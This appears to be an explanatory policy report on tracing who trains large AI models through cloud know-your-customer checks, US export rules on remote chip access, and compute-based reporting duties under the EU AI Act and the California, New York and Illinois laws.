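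Training a 400-billion-parameter model would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 4.2 trillion tokens if the model used every parameter for each token. But The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model* describes plans for "modular" designs such as mixture-of-experts, which need much less compute per token. It also lists the prize as up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year. To reach 10^25 FLOP in a year at 35% utilisation, the consortium would need the equivalent of about 920 H100s. A 2.5% share would provide that only if EuroHPC's total capacity were equivalent to about 37,000 H100s.

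EUROPA could cross the threshold. Pilz and colleagues counted the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s in the EU in March 2025, though their count includes both private and public machines and omits many of each. If EUROPA does cross the threshold, it may be the first model of that size whose trainer the public knew from an award of machine time before the model existed.

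## Identifying the customer behind rented compute

Unlike public supercomputing centres, which announce who they have awarded machine time to, cloud companies do not name their customers publicly. The names, addresses and payment details in a provider's records identify whoever opened the account, which may be a reseller, subsidiary or contractor rather than the company that ends up with the model.

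### Who may be behind an account

Some entries in a customer file are easy to fake. Anyone can seem to be in another country by routing traffic through a server there, and a billing address may belong to a firm that only receives other companies' mail. Payment details are better evidence because the bank has separately checked the account holder, though one company can pay another's bills.

Customers who rent a lot of hardware find it harder to stay anonymous. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, renting 2,048 H100s for 40 days would cost about $3.9 million. A provider that sets aside that much hardware will normally want a signed contract and some evidence that the customer can pay. It therefore probably knows which legal entity is renting the cluster, but it may not know who owns that entity or who will use the machines.

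Resellers buy capacity in bulk and rent it out in smaller amounts. The data centre's records then list the reseller as the customer, and only the reseller has records of who rented the capacity from it, which may be another reseller.

If the customer is a subsidiary, the name on the account can be accurate but reveal little about who controls the company. A company registered in Singapore might belong to a group run from Beijing or California. An investigator has to trace the ownership up to the "ultimate parent", the company at the top of the group.

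The investigator may also need to identify the customer's beneficial owners, the people who own or control it, whatever names appear on the paperwork. Ownership rules often set a minimum share, such as 25%, and a chain of companies can dilute a person's share below that minimum. For example, someone with 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the customer has an indirect stake of 24%. That person may still run the customer if nobody else has a large block of shares, so a good definition of beneficial ownership covers control as well as shareholding.

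The account holder may also be training a model for a client. An investigator could then trace the ownership correctly and still miss the company that ordered the model.

Suppose an exporter ships servers to a data centre in Malaysia. The data centre leases 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to a local start-up. The start-up belongs to an offshore holding company controlled by a technology company in Shanghai. Each supplier knows its own customer, but its ordinary business records need not mention the Shanghai company. Telemetry could show the data centre that somebody was training a large model, but not who the model was for.

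### A scheme borrowed from banking

Banks face the same problem with shell companies. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require them to verify their customers' identities and, for many corporate customers, to find out who owns or controls the company. Banks must also report suspicious transactions to the authorities. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to carry out similar checks.

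Their scheme has four parts:

1. The government and industry set a threshold of computing power high enough to leave ordinary customers alone, and revise it as frontier models grow.
2. Providers check customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk ones.
3. The government builds up the staff and expertise to run and enforce the scheme.
4. The US persuades other countries to adopt compatible rules, so that customers cannot avoid the checks by renting abroad.

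Egan and Heim argue that controlling access to rented computing is more precise than controlling chip sales. A government has little control over a chip once it has been exported, whereas a cloud provider can limit how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time. They also hope the reports would give officials early warning of sudden advances in AI.

The scheme would work best against a developer that rents one large cluster from one provider, rather than splitting its work among several to stay below the threshold with each. In banking, such splitting can be detected because banks send their reports to a central agency that can combine them. For computing, the agency would also need to recognise when customers with different names belong to the same group, so ownership checks matter even for customers who are individually below the threshold. But checking these smaller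 customers would lose much of the benefit of a high threshold.

### The January 2024 proposal

The US government came close to adopting such a scheme. In October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department in Executive Order 14110 to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the proposal in January 2024 as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*.

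The proposal combined identity checks with reports on training runs. Providers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, defined as people who exercise substantial control over a customer or own at least 25% of it. Providers would also have had to make sure their foreign resellers did the same.

When a provider learned that a foreign customer was training a model covered by the rule, it would have had 15 days to report:

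- the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses
- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- the expected start and end dates
- information about the customer's training practices and hardware
- the customer's cybersecurity practices, including how it protected the finished model.

Such a report would have combined the customer's identity with the compute used for a particular run, which neither job logs nor invoices do.

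Until Commerce decided which models to cover, Order 14110 covered a model only if its training run used more than 10^26 operations and the cluster was in one data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that peak would take about 101,000 H100s, based on the chip's 16-bit peak. But 38,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation, so a foreign customer could have trained a model above the compute threshold on a cluster too small to meet the other condition.

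Cloud companies and trade groups objected to the cost and scope of the proposal. A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so a rule about foreigners would have meant more paperwork for Americans too. Some objectors feared that foreign customers would move to providers outside the US. That risk seems serious for ordinary cloud services, which many companies sell, but it was probably smaller for clusters of tens of thousands of advanced accelerators, because few providers anywhere could supply them.

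Privacy was another concern. Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could probably recognise large-scale training without looking at the customer's code or data. But the provider would have had to rely on the customer for any information about the model's abilities, which were part of the proposed definition.

Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction behind the training-run reports. The identity checks were also based on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so Commerce could in principle revive them separately, but it does not appear to have done so.

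### Export controls reach rented chips

In November 2026, the US government returned to the question of who rents AI chips, this time through export controls. These had long stopped companies in China from buying the most advanced US chips, but a Chinese company could apparently still rent them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres grew up in South-East Asia to serve this demand. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

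BIS had already tightened the controls around this gap. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip exports to China, one licence condition requires the recipient to screen for unauthorised remote users. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that a November 2023 licence requirement covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever those subsidiaries are located (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026)).

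The new rule is Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, while BIS was still collecting comments. Its central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre outside the US if the sender knows two things about it:

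- The data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP".
- The access is "to or for" companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides on applications case by case.

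A data centre that imported its chips lawfully may still need a licence. If it later starts to provide more than the threshold to a restricted company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that this applies even if the chips stay in the same building with the same operator. The law firm adds that operators will therefore need a reliable way to measure how much TPP each customer can use.

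The rule covers running models as well as training them, so a licence application is not in itself evidence of training. The rule leaves out data centres inside the US, because nobody has exported the chips in them. National Law Review concludes that the rule's wording does not cover a Chinese company that rents capacity in the US. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have covered such a company if it trained a large enough model.

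### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Total processing performance (TPP) measures the speed of a chip. For the H100's 16-bit format, the calculation is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The result is the same for 8-bit arithmetic, because the higher speed and the shorter numbers cancel out. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 H100s are just enough to cross the threshold. National Law Review gives equivalents for other hardware:

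| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

To convert the threshold into training compute, an analyst first divides by the bit length. In 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second. Over a year at 40% utilisation, that comes to:

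(7.5 × 10^17) × 31,536,000 seconds × 0.40 = 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 1.4 times the compute used for Apertus and just under the EU's 10^25 threshold. A restricted company could therefore rent 757 H100s and train a model the size of Apertus in about 260 days without reaching the level at which its data centre needs a licence. With 8-bit arithmetic, it could perform up to twice as many operations, about 1.9 × 10^25 in a year.

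The threshold of 12 million TPP is low for a 10^26 FLOP model. A cluster at that limit would need more than ten years to train one in 16-bit arithmetic, so a restricted company that trained one on rented chips in a reasonable time would have to rent far more. The cluster condition in Order 14110 was about 133 times higher.

TPP measures capacity, so a customer who rents 1,000 H100s for a week is over the threshold, while one who rents 700 for three years uses far more compute but stays under it. A licence file that gives the aggregate TPP therefore shows only the maximum compute a customer could have used in a given period.

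The new threshold is much stricter than the one BIS says was already in force. BIS argues that an older provision, section 744.23, requires a licence when a restricted company remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, Chinese companies could have used 49,000 without exceeding that threshold. In a year at 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok-3. Under section 744.24, the data centre needs a licence once such companies use 758 of the chips.

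Nvidia had tried a similar majority test, telling data centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

### Linked data centres and customers' customers

A customer could try to avoid the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of several sites. To prevent this, the rule adds up access across "linked data centers", which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. The connection can be digital, so the sites need not be close together.

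The wording seems to let a customer split its work by renting from several unconnected companies, each of which would see only its own share. Using all those chips for one training run would be difficult without fast links between the sites, and adding the links might turn the sites into linked data centres. But the customer could train several smaller models separately, or generate training data at one site and train at another.

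The rule also leaves unclear whether a data centre has to add together the compute rented by separate restricted customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Suppose ten Chinese companies each rent 700 H100s at the same site. Each has about 11 million TPP, so the data centre needs no licence if customers are counted separately. Together they have about 111 million TPP. If all ten were fronts for one developer, it could perform about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Counting all restricted customers together would prevent a developer from using fronts to avoid the licence requirement, but ten unrelated companies with modest needs could then trigger it too.

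BIS also expects data centres to look beyond their direct customers. The preamble, which explains BIS's reasoning, extends "for" to a customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in that training or provides the company with models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that exporters will have to investigate customers more closely as a result. In the Malaysian example, the data centre would have to look past the reseller and the start-up to the company in Shanghai. The rule would still apply if the start-up were independent and training a model for that company under contract.

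Katten identify opaque reseller and broker arrangements as a risk for data centre owners. They recommend that owners ask customers to declare what they will use the machines for, including training, and that contracts ban resale to restricted companies and include a right to audit. The declaration might be more useful to an investigator than anything the rule requires, because it could link a named customer to a stated training project.

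### Missing information counts against the seller

The licence requirement depends on the seller's knowledge, which in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Without further rules, a seller might prefer not to ask who uses its chips.

Under the rule, exporters are expected to obtain enough information about a foreign data centre's KYC checks to show BIS, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes this as layered KYC, because the exporter checks the data centre's checks on its customers.

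The ownership checks cover more companies than the licence requirement. The requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, but the checks also cover control by persons in restricted countries. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to prevent companies from escaping the rules through restructurings or spin-offs. A company that moved its headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore while its founders stayed in China and kept control could therefore show up in a KYC file, even if it was unclear whether the company needed a licence.

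Sellers can only pass on what data centres tell them. If an operator accepts a reseller's false statement in good faith, its file will look complete but name the wrong customer. The presumption is most effective when someone withholds information, and much less so when they lie convincingly, though sellers and operators can reduce that risk by checking company registers and payment records.

### Recommender systems and monthly reports

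The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. The system must do nothing else, and one that generates text, images, software or other new content does not qualify. To use the exemption, the supplier must give BIS information including the customer's identity, the aggregate TPP and the checks performed, according to Katten. Katten also notes a contradiction in BIS's explanation, part of which suggests that data centres serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days, and advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

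A customer could use the exemption to hide language model training, because it can run on the same accelerators. A detector that only recognises training would not help much, since developers also have to train recommender systems. An operator would need measurements that distinguish one type of model from another, or access to the customer's code.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Recipients with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

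These reports are useful for finding large clusters. If one showed 10,000 H100s going to a US company's data centre in Malaysia, officials could calculate that the site could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP a year at 40% utilisation. They would know who owned the chips and might learn the names of some other users. But the reports are not required to include training runs or the hours each customer used.

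### The deadline for existing customers

Data centres that provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies before the rule took effect have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. They risk future export restrictions if they miss the deadline. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it.

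BIS does not define "significant volume" for this purpose. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that the term probably means the 12 million TPP threshold. A cautious operator close to that figure might apply anyway, or drop the customer. The deadline could produce a batch of files on existing rentals, but it could drive some customers away before anyone has recorded what they were doing.

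### Does BIS have the authority?

The dispute over the rule's legal basis is about whether BIS, whose powers concern the movement of goods, software and technology, can regulate a service. In its earlier advice, BIS said that a cloud company "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale takes this support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a change in the law, and says it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

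BIS's position is easiest to defend when an exporter is about to ship chips. Export controls already restrict some shipments because of what the recipient will do with the goods, and remote use by a Chinese company can be treated as one more restricted use. The position is harder to defend when a foreign data centre gains a new customer, because BIS has to call that a transfer even though the chips stay in the same building with the same operator. If a court accepted only the first argument, exporters would still have to collect ownership information before each sale, but BIS would lose much of its power to restrict customers who arrive later.

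The rule's treatment of past rentals is also controversial. BIS says that the restriction on exports "for an entity" in China has always covered cases where a restricted company was the buyer or the main remote user, not only chips that the entity received. It urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". Self-reports would give officials a rare account of who used foreign clusters before the new rule, but companies that expect to win the legal argument have little reason to file them.

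### What the new files could tell an investigator

| Record | Who holds it | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Applicant and BIS | The parties, the hardware and its intended use |
| KYC file | Data centre, with enough for the exporter to show BIS | Customers and their links to restricted owners |
| Recommender report | Supplier and BIS | The customer, its aggregate TPP and the checks made |
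| Monthly shipment report | Exporter and BIS | Chip owners, their ultimate parents and some other users |
| Self-disclosure | Company and BIS | Past rentals that may have broken the older rule |

The rule should make it easier for US officials to name Chinese developers that rent large clusters abroad. A licence application could identify the developer and the size of its cluster before training starts. That is better evidence than an ordinary cloud account, which may show only a reseller's name. The public will see little of this information because US law protects the confidentiality of export licence applications.

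The rule does not create a general register of training runs. It does not require data centres to report a run's total FLOP, its dates or the name of the resulting model, though BIS could ask for such details before granting a licence. It also does not cover restricted companies that rent less than the threshold, use data centres in the US or train on Chinese chips.

For developers from most other countries, the main effect is on data centres' private records. A data centre has to check all its customers to find out which ones have restricted owners, so a British or American company renting 10,000 H100s in Malaysia may have to answer the same ownership questions as a Chinese one. The data centre would then know more about who was behind the account, but would not have to tell BIS that the company had trained a model.

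## Laws that make developers report their training runs

Suppliers see a training run only from the outside, but the developer knows the model's name, size and compute, so a filing from the developer could link all three to a company. The US government briefly had a scheme to collect such filings, and the EU has one now. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the largest models, but these mostly concern safety plans and accidents rather than compute.

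### The federal scheme that ended in 2025

Executive Order 14110 covered American developers as well as foreign cloud customers. For developers, it used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the government can demand information from industry. A company that was training or planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, including who held the model's parameters, how the company protected them and how the model performed in safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

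The order separately required anyone who acquired or owned a very large cluster to report its location and computing power, even if they never trained a model on it. This applied to clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. At 35% utilisation, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 33 days. Officials could have compared these reports with those on training runs and asked about any cluster that had no matching run.

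In September 2024, BIS proposed to make the reports quarterly. A US company would have had to declare any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. BIS expected the rule to cover at most about 15 companies. Under the Defense Production Act, a company that wilfully ignored such a demand could be fined up to $10,000, and the people responsible could be imprisoned for up to a year.

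President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS finalized the rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the order at least showed that reporting based on compute can work administratively, but concedes that nobody had tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if companies tried to evade them. The first claim seems too strong, because the department collected some information from developers in 2024 but never started the quarterly system.

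### Notification to the European Commission

The EU AI Act sets two levels of duty for developers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Its provider, usually the company that developed it and offers it in the EU, must keep technical documentation that includes the training compute. The provider does not have to send this documentation to the Commission's AI Office unless the office asks for it. Providers of open models are exempt from this duty unless the model reaches the higher level.

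The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold or the provider learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines expect developers to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins, since they have to plan how many chips they need. The Commission could therefore learn who is training a model months before anyone can use it.

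The notification must include information showing that the model has met the threshold. Because the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, a developer could in good faith estimate that a run of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP fell just below the threshold.

A provider can argue in its notification that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk. Bommasani and colleagues list criteria it may use, including the number of parameters, the amount of data, energy consumption, test results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models that the numerical rule does not cover.

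The duty to notify has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A provider that breaks the rules, or gives the AI Office false information in response to a request, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so some older models may be missing from the Commission's files. The Act does not cover models that never reach the EU market, however much compute was used to train them.

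### California's reports to an emergency agency

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the law's main requirements are that developers of frontier models publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report serious safety incidents.

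The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, part of SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have all of its duties. These large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that meets only the compute threshold must publish a less detailed report (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Every developer the law covers must report a serious incident within 15 days.

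California's SB 53 does not require developers to register. The Office of Emergency Services will learn the names of large developers that send it risk summaries, but these summaries are confidential and cover risks rather than compute. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

### New York's register of developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is the most useful state law for identifying developers because it creates a public list of them. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register before the law takes effect, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

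The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds as California's law. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, so a new subsidiary with no income counts as large if its group's revenue was high enough.

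A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model wholly or partly in New York. The statement lists every name under which the company does business, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, and three contacts. If the company or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer or did so in the previous five years. The person with an indirect 24% stake in the previous section's example could stay below the 25% limit in the abandoned federal rule for cloud customers, but would be far above New York's 5% threshold. Publicly traded companies need to name only owners of 50% or more.

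The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes significantly or the company transfers ownership of the model. An investigator with access to successive statements could therefore track changes of ownership that would not appear in the model's name or technical report.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the scheme. It must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, without their contact details. The Act does not specify whether the list will include owners. Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, but the Act does not exempt disclosure statements, so a journalist could request one. DIGIT might still withhold parts of it on other grounds, such as trade secrecy.

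A company's presence on the list will be good evidence that it has trained, or at least started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP, though a company might register as a precaution if its estimate of compute is close to the threshold. The Act does not require the statement to include the model's name, its training compute or the dates of the run. DIGIT has the power to require more information, and the register would be far more useful for tracing models if it included a field for each model and its training compute.

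New York also requires developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model, but this will not fill the gap. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A developer can include this information in the longer "system card" that many companies already publish. Companies also publish these cards for smaller models, so a card is not evidence that a model is above the threshold unless the developer states that it published the card to comply with the Act.

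National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write a memorandum recording how they classified each model, what they assumed about its compute, their group's revenue and their connections with New York. Investigators could answer most of their questions from this memorandum, which would be the best record of all, but it may stay inside the company because the Act does not require developers to file it.

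### Whose compute counts when a company modifies a model

New York and EU law could differ on who is responsible for a modified model. This could happen if a company took another developer's open model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and used a further 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train it on new data.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. A third of 2 × 10^26 is about 6.7 × 10^25, so this company would be just over the threshold. If it offered the model in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission.

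New York counts both the original training and later fine-tuning toward a model's total, which puts the modified model well above 10^26. But the Act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" at least that much computing power. The most natural reading is that a company must have used that much itself, and this company used less. It probably has no duties under the Act, although the wording is somewhat ambiguous. The Act gives no formula for calculating compute, whereas the Commission has published one with examples.

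### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as closely following the thresholds and definitions in California's and New York's laws. The bill text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) defines affiliates in the same words as New York's law, as persons who control a company, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it.

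Large developers will send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. They must report serious incidents to that agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). From 1 January 2027, they must also have a disclosure statement on file with the agency, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. These statements would give Illinois officials a list of large developers too.

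The main new requirement in the Illinois law is an annual audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither of the other two states requires developers to hire an independent party to check their compliance. Audits start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. To decide whether a company has met its duties, an auditor will need to know which of its models the law covers. That would be a reason to look at the company's compute estimates, though people outside the audit might never see the result.

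### The regimes compared

| | Federal order (lapsed) | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Over 10^26 FLOP, or a very large cluster | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Over 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| **Who files** | Developers and cluster owners | Providers offering models in the EU | Mainly large developers | Mainly large developers | Mainly large developers |
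| **What they file** | Training plans, security and test results; cluster size and location | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Risk summaries, incidents | Names and owners, risk summaries, incidents | Disclosure statement, risk summaries, incidents |
| **Recipient** | Commerce Department | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency; Attorney General for incidents |
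| **What becomes public** | Nothing by default | List of models with systemic risk | Safety frameworks, model reports | Safety frameworks, model reports, list of large developers | Safety frameworks |
| **Who checks or enforces** | Commerce Department | AI Office | Attorney General | DIGIT and Attorney General | Independent auditor from 2028; Attorney General |
| **Maximum penalty** | $10,000 or a year in prison, or both | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | $1 million, then $3 million |
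| **In force** | October 2023 to January 2025 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

The two lists of most interest to the public are New York's and the EU's. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. New York's list is organised by company and the EU's by model, so someone could use the first to find companies that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and the second to find those companies' models above 10^25. But the Act does not require the Commission to include each model's compute, so if a company has several models on the EU list, the lists alone would not show which of them passed 10^26.

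A missing name is weaker evidence than a listed one. A model could be absent from the EU's list because it is not available in the EU, because it is old enough that its provider has not yet had to report it, or because its provider persuaded the Commission that it was safe. A developer with revenue below $500 million will not be in New York's register.

### Who would notice a false or missing report

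*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU and the lapsed federal order both rely on compute figures that developers calculate themselves, with no independent technical way to check the figures or confirm that a developer has declared every run. The state laws have the same weakness, because developers decide for themselves whether they exceed the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues warn that this can lead to "widespread null compliance", in which companies conclude that a law does not apply to them and report nothing. They cite earlier AI rules in New York as an example.

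New York has some staff to look for developers that have not registered. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will test advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. Neither body's announced work includes checking compute. The Paypers adds that the state can act against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson would not explain how.

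The penalties in New York are small for companies of this size. A developer that fails to register, or leaves false information in its statement, can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. By comparison, a training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s costs about $160 million, assuming 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. Only large developers can incur the higher penalties of $1 million and $3 million, which apply to offences such as failing to publish a framework or report an incident. Smaller frontier developers must publish a model report, but the Act has no fine for failing to do so.

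For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, an EU fine of 3% would be $600 million, or 200 times New York's highest penalty for a single violation. Large developers that want to sell in Europe therefore have a stronger reason to give the Commission an accurate figure than to keep New York's register up to date.

The federal government may also challenge the state laws. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but if a court struck down the RAISE Act, the public list of developers would probably disappear.

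### The argument over compute thresholds

The best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer has to plan its compute before training begins, but can only test a model's abilities once the model exists and count its users after release. Bommasani and colleagues add that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, and that whoever operates or monitors the machines may be able to check the figure. A regulator has few other ways to find out who is training a large model while the training is going on.

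The argument against compute thresholds is that training compute is a poor measure of risk. Models that generate text, images or video need very different amounts of compute, so a single threshold treats them unequally. Compute also doesn't reflect how a developer distributes a model or how many people come to depend on it. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers increasingly use compute in ways that a training total may not capture, which the next section discusses. They advise that compute thresholds "should not be used alone" and would work best as an easy first filter for developers who need closer attention. More than 60 people and organisations commented on a draft of their report. Those who discussed compute thresholds disagreed about whether to keep them, but all accepted that they have serious flaws.

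Most of these objections matter less to an investigator than to a safety regulator, because a filing for a 10^26 FLOP model identifies its developer even if the model is harmless. But a reporting threshold is useful only if it is low enough to include the models in question, and there is no agreement on whether thresholds should rise or fall.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. Otherwise, as developers spend more, a rule meant for the few most advanced models will cover more and more ordinary ones. If compute grows 4.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a tenfold increase in the threshold would compensate for only about 19 months of growth. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers build a model of a given ability with less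 compute. A regulator concerned about a fixed level of ability should therefore lower the threshold over time, while one that wants to watch only the leading developers should raise it. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold but gives no formula for doing so. In California, the Department of Technology may advise lawmakers on whom the law should cover.

### Revenue, spending and ability as alternatives

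A revenue test is easy to check from a company's accounts and spares small firms the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor guide to who can train a large model. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general tests of company size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can develop very influential models, while a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. California adopted a revenue test three months after their report came out. The test avoids covering large companies that are only experimenting, because it applies only to companies that have already passed 10^26 FLOP.

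Money from investors is not revenue, so a start-up that had raised $1 billion and sold nothing could still spend about $320 million on a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP without having to register in New York. It could remain unregistered until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

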